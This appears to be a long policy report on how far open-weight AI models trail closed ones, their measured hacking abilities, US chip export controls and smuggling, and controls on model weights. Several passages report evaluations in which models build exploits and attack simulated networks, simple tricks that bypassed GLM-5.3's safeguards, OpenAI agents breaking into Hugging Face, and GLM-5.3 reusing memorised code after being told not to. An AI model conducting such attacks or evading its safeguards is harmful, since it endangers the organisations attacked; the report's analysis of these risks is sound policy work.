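Other evidence suggests that the gap is larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, sometimes by accident, which raises a model's score without making it more useful. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected K3 was better at tests than at practical work and guessed it was about six months behind. All these comparisons also leave out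 the models that American companies keep in-house, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability at six to ten months through most of 2025, so it has narrowed in that area. Raschka finds no steady trend in general ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

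Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, sees faster convergence. It used METR's measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months and calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would draw level after

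(4.4 / 5.5) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That seems unlikely, because a follower that has drawn level has nobody left to learn from.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed public test of an open model's hacking ability. The two institutes published it on 23 July, days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

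One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw, has to build an attack that uses it, and earns points for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But K3 never reached the last stage, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

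The other part was AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a target and network access.

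These results were preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests could be run, so the estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is very uncertain. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody defended the simulated network, which also contained a route its designers had put there on purpose.

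K3 once took over a whole network but never completed a browser attack. Known methods can be enough to take over a badly run network, while an attack on Chrome needs a new one. GTG-1002 also relied mostly on open-source tools, so the network test may be a better guide to the danger to an ordinary company.

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the earlier K3 had scored only 33, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. This fits Anthropic's finding that general reasoning ability helps with hacking even when the training examples contain little about it. Anyone who has the weights could also train the model on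 the removed material.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, compared with 54.4 for GLM-5.3, 83 for Fable 5.1 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is a very large improvement in about three months on the earlier Kimi model's 32 per cent, even if testers scored the two models somewhat differently.

### Who gains, and what they still need

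A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro is hard to run because it needs many chips. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 says its file is 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, which is about as large, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, while Mozilla lists 64 or more for serving many users.

Renting makes this much less of an obstacle. If one such chip rents for $5 an hour, eight cost $40 an hour, or about $1,900 for a weekend and $350,000 for a year. A gang could pay for the weekend, and almost any government could pay for the year. GLM-5.3 needs even less hardware. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at half a byte each it takes up 160 gigabytes and fits on a single chip with 288 gigabytes of memory. Hardware costs therefore protect ordinary companies less than the size of the largest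 Kimi model suggests.

Criminals need less technical skill as AI models do more of the technical work, though they still have to choose victims, hide, and turn stolen data into money. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which tested Zhipu's model for Anthropic, found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. In the same tests, The Straits Times reports, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had given only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, but about five months later anyone could download a model close to it.

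Anthropic has an interest here too, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the attacks in its tests. The model completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

Small groups that want biological or nuclear weapons gain much less, because they also need materials. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. A group could therefore get text that a closed model would withhold, but it would still need a laboratory, samples and people with practical laboratory skills.

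Middle powers probably gain the most, because many of them already have the state laboratories, engineers and intelligence agencies that smaller groups lack, and they can buy or rent enough chips to run a model. They can't easily train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of doing so grows two to three and a half times a year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. With an open model, such a state can use the model in secret and keep it permanently, as it could with stolen weights.

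### Why a few months matter differently

A lag of three to seven months can reassure a government about keeping its lead but still alarm it about attacks.

A company's competitive advantage depends on how its model compares with its rivals'. If an American company has the best model and a Chinese one publishes its equal three months later, the American company can no longer charge a premium for that model, but by then it usually has a better one. Matching the older model gives the Chinese company little advantage over the American one. The gap in capability may even grow while the gap in time shrinks, because the months are now "denser", as Mowshowitz puts it, with more progress in each.

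How dangerous a weapon is depends on its target. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 13th among all models in one comparison of AI agents when its weights were released, but it is still dangerous to a hospital whose network it can break into.

For software the target can change, so the lag is useful as a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders to whom Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Suppose that defenders repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. When an equally capable open model arrives, the share still open to attack is

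after seven months: 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

after four months: 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Shortening the lag from seven months to four would nearly double the number of unrepaired flaws available to attackers. Actual repair rates vary widely, and some systems are never repaired.

Publishing a security fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the period after a Firefox fix is published but before it reaches users' computers. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Software makers may therefore have to deliver fixes much sooner after publishing them.

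A head start helps defenders less in biology. Governments can stockpile medicines and watch for outbreaks, but nobody can make a whole population immune to a new pathogen within four months. If an open model ever gives serious help with a biological weapon, it could keep doing so for many years.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The evidence about GLM-5.3 suggests that any given level of ability can be confined for only about half a year. Holding back the newest level for a few months still has some value if defenders use the time.

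### The case for openness

An incident in July supports the case for open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the company's staff asked closed frontier models for help, but safeguards blocked the requests. They then defended themselves with Zhipu's open model, GLM. The analyst firm RedMonk describes the incident in a review of open models, which appears in Japanese in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026). A defender in an emergency has no time to prove its good intentions to a supplier. But faster vetting of defenders would also have solved the problem, without giving attackers the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their strongest models for security work, but an organisation that registers only after an attack has begun may be too late.

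Independence has benefits beyond security and protection against being cut off. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Large companies had little reason to sell either product. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and these examples involve small systems that nobody would use as weapons. They are a good reason not to restrict open models in general, but they do little to justify publishing the most capable ones.

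Open weights also let outsiders test a model without asking its developer. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which helped it reach correct answers. Anyone with the weights can repeat such a test on the same model years later, while a company can change or withdraw a closed model. But explaining an open model's behavior is harder than observing it, because weights are hard to interpret and, as Mozilla found, none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of the training data.

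The commercial argument for open models has the most powerful supporters. Open models push prices down and let businesses change suppliers. After the White House hinted at restrictions in July, 235 companies signed a letter opposing them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and eventually Google and OpenAI, @IT reports. Many signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

China's reasons for releasing weights are partly strategic. RedMonk thinks Beijing sees open models as a way to reach its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and cites state support for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, including a fund of about $8 billion. If foreign programmers build their products on Chinese models, China gains influence over standards and a market that American companies would otherwise have. Because the weights are public, foreign customers who worry about sending their data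 to China can run the model on their own computers instead.

The companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Alibaba uses its models to attract customers to its cloud service, and a less famous company such as Moonshot gains users it would have struggled to win with a closed product. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, Chinese laboratories had 73 per cent of tokens in early December and American ones had 19 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026). OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, since American models had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter. Chinese developers are winning mainly among customers who choose by price, and it is hard to earn much from them.

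This may limit how long they keep publishing their best work. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model. Meta, which did more than anyone to start the practice, has kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks so that selected security companies could examine the model first, but RedMonk finds that developers' reasons for such delays are increasingly commercial. If a company stopped publishing, its later abilities would spread more slowly, but the models it had already released would stay in circulation.

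## Controls on chips and computing power

Anyone can download an open model, but running many copies of it takes chips. Chips are the part of AI most like the strategic goods of the past, and the United States has spent four years trying to keep the best ones from China.

If a company in Shanghai uses a chip for an hour, a company in California can't use it for that hour, though both could use the same model weights at once. Developers need chips to train models and to run them, so a country short of chips falls behind in both. Chips are also bulky in the quantities developers need. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, once played down smuggling by pointing out that its Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

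### Who makes the chips

Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chips, according to IAPS, but it doesn't manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. It uses ASML's machines to print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. American export law applies to chips made in Taiwan because their makers use American technology.

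The American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. AI chips also need a very fast type of memory, which America has barred from sale to China since December 2024. China can't yet make enough of its own. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16 per cent of this year's AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. For the rest it relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

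### The same model on different numbers of chips

80,000 Hours also reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose one state steals a model from another, and one of the two has 16 times as much computing power. Their models are now equally good, but the state with more computing power can run 16 million copies if the other can run one million.

Copies that break into different networks, or run different experiments, add up, so the larger state gets 16 times as much done. If all the copies work on one problem, the benefit depends on how hard it is. Say that each copy has an independent chance of one in ten million of finding a weakness in a cipher. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about

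with one million copies: 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.10

with 16 million copies: 1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.80

If each copy's chance were one in 100,000, both states would almost certainly succeed. Extra compute therefore helps most with problems at the limit of what the model can do. A state that only wanted to break into a few badly defended networks would do almost as well without the other 15 million copies.

The factor of 16 is too high for this example, though. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a study by the American think tank Institute for Progress, applies it to computing power for training, but a state can use its whole stock of computing power to run copies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts the ratio of total American to Chinese computing power at six or seven to one in 2027, unless enforcement becomes much stricter. Older figures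 from IAPS imply a ratio of five to one, with the United States holding 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 per cent. At six to one, the larger state would run six million copies and have a 45 per cent chance of finding the weakness.

The ratio for new chips is far higher, about 50 to one, counting those that TSMC makes for American companies. China has more computing power than its own chip output would suggest because about 65 per cent of it comes from American-designed chips, which Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented.

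### Four years of rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year. In October 2023 the department tightened the limits to cover these chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the calculating power of its H200 but enough memory bandwidth to run models very well. China bought almost 1.5 million H20s before the department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025.

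American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world in its AI Diffusion Rule, but in May, days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It also let H20 sales resume that summer. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Officials considered the decision a compromise between selling China Nvidia's newest chips and selling it none, which they thought would help Huawei.

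In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. It capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers, which allowed about 890,000 chips, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that Chinese buyers also had to vet remote users of the chips and keep out blacklisted ones. IAPS doubted that anyone could enforce such conditions inside China.

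By the end of May, US officials had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House committee released in November. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, so delivery of all the approved chips would equal about a fifth of ServerNews's figure for China's computing power this year, which is 4.6 million H100s' worth. But the chips may not all be delivered. Chinese officials told some companies that purchases would be allowed only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

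None of these rules clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each engineer carried it on 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

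A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this loophole. Companies now need a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, where

total processing performance = trillions of operations a second × bits per number

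An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the limit is equal to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

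The government may have to defend the rule in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise companies that selling computing time was a service outside its export rules, and it had asked Congress to extend its authority by law. The department now maintains that selling computing time to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised many of the companies involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

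### What the controls have achieved

Chinese companies want far more chips than they can get. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, approval would have added about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply.

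The Institute for Progress (IFP) has estimated the effect of lifting the controls on the H200. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would have only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The two ranges don't overlap, but each is wide because it depends on Chinese demand and on how much of the newest American chips' speed developers can use.

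Lack of money explains part of the gap. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Those two companies would be far behind even if they could buy any chip they wanted. Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer, so the controls probably hold them back more.

The controls have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they could not follow them closely, which suggests how large a gap the chip shortage would cause by itself. Distillation and other ways of following have cut the gap to six or seven months.

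The November rule could increase the lag. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, because the rented ones are in larger clusters. ChinaTalk calculates that every ten percentage points of this rented supply that the rule stops would add a little over a month to China's lag in frontier compute by the end of 2028, so stopping half would add five to six months. Rhodium Group finds that a broader crackdown that also stops smuggling and H200 sales would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

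These are projections, and the rule is less than three weeks old. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Zhipu is delaying releases, DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, and the gap between Chinese and American models may widen to nine months. The day after the rule took effect, a data-centre operator that serves Alibaba gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Companies can have other reasons for such decisions, so the response to the February deadline will be better evidence of the rule's effect.

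### Smuggling and renting

Many people doubt that the controls can work when so many chips get through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power. It estimates the total in two ways, getting about 530,000 from reported cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and about 700,000 from evidence about sellers on China's grey market. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered.

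In December 2025 an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the officer saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The indictment alleges that the company had sent servers worth at least $510 million to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found in Chinese government records that chips also reach China through purchases by universities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate banking committee that he believed it was happening, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

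Supporters of the controls reply that the United States has barely tried to enforce them. It had eight export-control officers abroad last year, only one of them in Southeast Asia, and should have 20 by the end of this year. After American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for chip exports, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, though some of that trade may have moved to other routes. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI computing to use software that checks where its chips are. Nvidia has opposed a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

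Renting is easier to police because a data centre can't move, but the new rule has gaps. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which video or product to show next. ByteDance runs such systems and also develops advanced models, and an inspector would struggle to tell from outside which one a cluster was used for. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. Some small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers.

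### Chinese chips

Huang has argued for years that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which will use the revenue to catch up. For now Huawei is a long way behind. SMIC, which makes its chips, has to use an older manufacturing process because it can't buy ASML's best machines. Even with very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* found that Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Feith told Congress in June 2026 that Huawei's latest chip was still not as good as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

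The longer-term outlook is much less certain. Rhodium Group estimates that under strict controls, the American advantage in 2030 will be 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5-fold if it grows quickly. Rapid growth would be a serious problem for anyone who expects the controls to last. Selling China more chips might not prevent that growth, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 to protect its own industry. China seems determined to replace Nvidia whatever Washington does, though controls may give its companies another reason to hurry.

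### Better methods

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes DeepSeek's success as a catch-22 for the controls. Either the ban worked and DeepSeek succeeded without American chips, or DeepSeek got the chips illegally and the ban failed. A third possibility is that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which was nearly as good as the H100 and could be legally sold to China until October 2023. In that case, its success shows that the first rules were too loose but is little evidence about tighter ones.

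Some go further and argue that scarcity helps China by forcing its engineers to be inventive. IAPS answers that if having fewer chips were an advantage, governments would tax chip imports and companies would sell theirs. Both are doing the opposite. Chinese developers have become very efficient, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that analysts credit the developers' progress to this efficiency and to distillation. But many of these developers publish their methods, which American companies can then use on many more chips.

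A better version of the objection is that China may have a different goal. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficient models, wide adoption and uses in the physical world than about having the most advanced model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises Congress, adds that Chinese factories produce data as they use AI, and that this data helps improve the models. Controls on training chips do little to stop this. If Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, the controls may be protecting a lead in the less important of the two.

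### The cost to American companies

Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China fell from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*, and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, thought the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion by 2026. Nvidia could have spent some of the lost revenue on research. But as long as chips are scarce, it can sell those chips to other customers. Amazon, for example, expects to have too little computing power for its cloud customers this year and next. This argument would be much weaker if American spending on AI fell and chips went unsold.

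Retaliation could do more harm than lost sales. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, which American electronics and weapons makers need. IAPS cites the 1941 American oil embargo against Japan as evidence that a government can control a strategic resource. The embargo limited Japan's supply, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later.

### What compute thresholds miss

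Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, dispute the assumption that an AI system's danger is proportional to the computing power used to build it. Some military uses of AI don't need frontier chips, so no limit on those chips would stop them. For example, the Ukrainian army uses models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on small computers with about one-fourteenth the power of an H200 chip. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

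Such small models can change the exchange ratio, which compares what each side loses with what it destroys. If a $500 drone hits its target one time in five, each hit costs $2,500. If a small model steers the drone over the last few hundred metres and raises the hit rate to three in five, each hit costs about $830. An army that can destroy a vehicle worth millions at that price may care more about the small model than about the newest version of Claude.

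Gupta and Reddie also blame the thresholds for the reversals in American policy. The US government never defined which harm the controls should prevent, so when it decided to allow sales of the H200 to China, officials argued about business and competitiveness rather than about what the Chinese army could do with the chips. They propose to define a weaponised AI system by what it can do or what someone intends to do with it, and to test for this directly.

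Thresholds based on training compute miss small models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, far more than models as small as the Ukrainian ones use. Limits on individual chips have a similar weakness. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards made for gaming and design this year because the cards fall just under the limits.

Small models are a good reason not to rely on chip controls alone, but a weaker reason to give them up. A model that recognises radars can't break into a bank or do AI research, and a state that wants to run millions of copies of a model that can do those things will still need a very large number of chips. Controls based on what a model can do have problems too. Gupta and Reddie's definition covers any system with an immediate capability to create an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could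 include nearly every good model. Tests can show what a finished model does, but they can't stop a foreign army from training its own. To stop small models, governments would have to control the cheap processors in ordinary robots and cameras, which far too many companies make and use for controls to work.

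## Controls on model weights and outputs

Customs officers can stop a truckload of chips at a port, but anyone who has a model's weights can send a copy abroad over an ordinary internet connection. A government that wants to control weights therefore has to act while someone within its reach can still decide what happens to them.

| Moment | What a government can demand | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
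| Before release | Tests, a licence or a delay before a developer publishes or sells a model | Developers in other countries |
| Transfer | A licence before a company sends weights to a foreign firm or data centre | Thieves, and anyone who downloads published weights |
| Hosting | That cloud companies refuse certain models or customers | Anyone with enough chips of their own |
| Use | That people on its territory avoid a model, or avoid certain uses of it | Users abroad, and users nobody catches |

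Governments can control a model most effectively before its release, because one company still holds every copy. But that is also when they know least about what the model can do, and they can give orders only to developers in their own countries. A few days before Kimi K3's weights were due out, British and American testers reported that the model could attack small company networks by itself, but neither government could make Moonshot, its Chinese developer, delay the release.

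Controls that apply later miss more people. One copy of GLM-5.3 runs on a single server, so a rule for cloud companies might stop a gang from running a thousand copies but would do little to stop it from running one.

### What happened to encryption

The United States has tried to control the export of software before. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Companies could easily get permission to export only weak versions, typically with keys of 40 bits. Such a key has

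2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as long.

US export controls on encryption failed mainly because programmers abroad could write strong encryption themselves, using published mathematics and ordinary computers. American companies lost sales while their foreign competitors sold the stronger product. The rules also exempted printed books, so supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, published its source code in print. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Federal investigators pursued PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The government lifted most of the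 controls in January 2000.

Because of export rules, many ordinary products sold abroad for most of a decade had encryption that an intelligence agency could break. The weak versions remained in software after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use export-grade keys from the 1990s.

A published model is as hard to recall as the encryption program PGP was, but a frontier model is harder to make. A few good programmers could write an encryption program in months, while a frontier model takes a very large number of scarce chips. If the United States withholds a closed model's weights, few foreigners can make a substitute. They may not have to wait long for one, though, because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Once a comparable open model is available, the old complaint of American software companies,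 that customers could get the same thing elsewhere, applies again.

### The American rule on closed weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the items that need an export licence, under ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It excluded closed models trained with less compute and all open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

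The rule reached well beyond American companies. Its text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, also covered weights that a foreign company produced in a data centre abroad, if the data centre used American-controlled chips. Further training did not free a model from the rule. Companies based in close allied countries could receive weights without a licence, provided that they stored them securely. They had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave. Any connection through which somebody could extract the weights within six months had to be restricted to a narrow purpose, such as answering customers' requests. For a 1.4-terabyte file, this would apply to any connection faster than

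1.4 × 10¹² × 8 / (182 × 86,400) ≈ 710,000 bits a second

This resembles the limit on outgoing data that RAND had recommended as a defence against state hackers. The rule would therefore have made theft from some foreign data centres harder, as well as restricting deliberate exports.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the exemption for published weights looks odd. The government required a licence for weights that companies already kept private, but not for weights that anyone could download. The exemption makes more sense as a way to protect secrets, since published weights are no longer secret, than as a way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, since a developer could avoid the licence by publishing the weights.

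The threshold also became outdated. As ChinaTalk notes, estimates put every Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 below it, yet one of them, Kimi K3, could break into small company networks by itself. A closed model trained with as little computing power would not have needed a licence.

Nobody had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule before 15 May 2025, and two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. This did not repeal the rule, though many people thought it had. The department sent the White House a final rule to repeal parts of the framework in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, noted that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of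 Federal Regulations. It also found that the refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

A month later, the department restricted Anthropic's two newest models by private letter. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration had an existing control on models that it would not enforce, and had now invented another. The department removed the old control on weights in November 2026. The United States now has no general licence requirement for weights, though the June letter shows how quickly officials can impose a requirement on a single company.

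### How far American law reaches open models

Khawam argues that export controls can still apply to open models, but only at the right chokepoints. One chokepoint for an American open model, such as Amazon's Ergo, is the decision to publish it. The government could in principle require a licence to publish, if Congress and the courts allowed it.

The United States needs other means to control a Chinese model. It can limit the chips on which the developer trains the next version, or put pressure on the American companies that distribute and run the model, or on its American users. If Washington revived the 2025 rule for foreign-made weights, dropped the exemption for publication and lowered the threshold, a Chinese company that had trained a model on Nvidia chips in Thailand would legally need an American licence to publish it. The company would probably ignore this, but an American site that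 hosted the file could be breaking the law. Downloads would move to Chinese sites within hours, and the rule would mainly hurt American businesses that obey the law.

American officials have gone back and forth on whether they want such powers. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, contrasted the administration's support for open models with an earlier debate in Washington about banning them. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds that his warning treats ordinary competition as dumping. Free models are little threat if customers still pay for the best closed ones, and customers who stop paying have decided that the extra ability isn't worth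 the price.

That addresses the commercial complaint but not the security one, since lower prices don't help a hospital attacked with a free model. Just Security doubts that export controls would help the hospital either. To comply, developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access. The checks would also do little to stop misuse by people inside the United States.

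Tech Policy Press takes a middle position. It opposes a ban on open models but wants all developers, open or closed, to reduce foreseeable risks before release. This duty would not single out foreign developers or open models. A government could enforce it fairly easily against Amazon, but could enforce it against Moonshot only if Moonshot wanted something in return, such as access to American customers.

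### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means making people get permission before they publish. Requiring a licence to release model weights might count as prior restraint.

Export controls on encryption were challenged as restrictions on free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued over the licence requirement. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court also found that the First Amendment protects source code.

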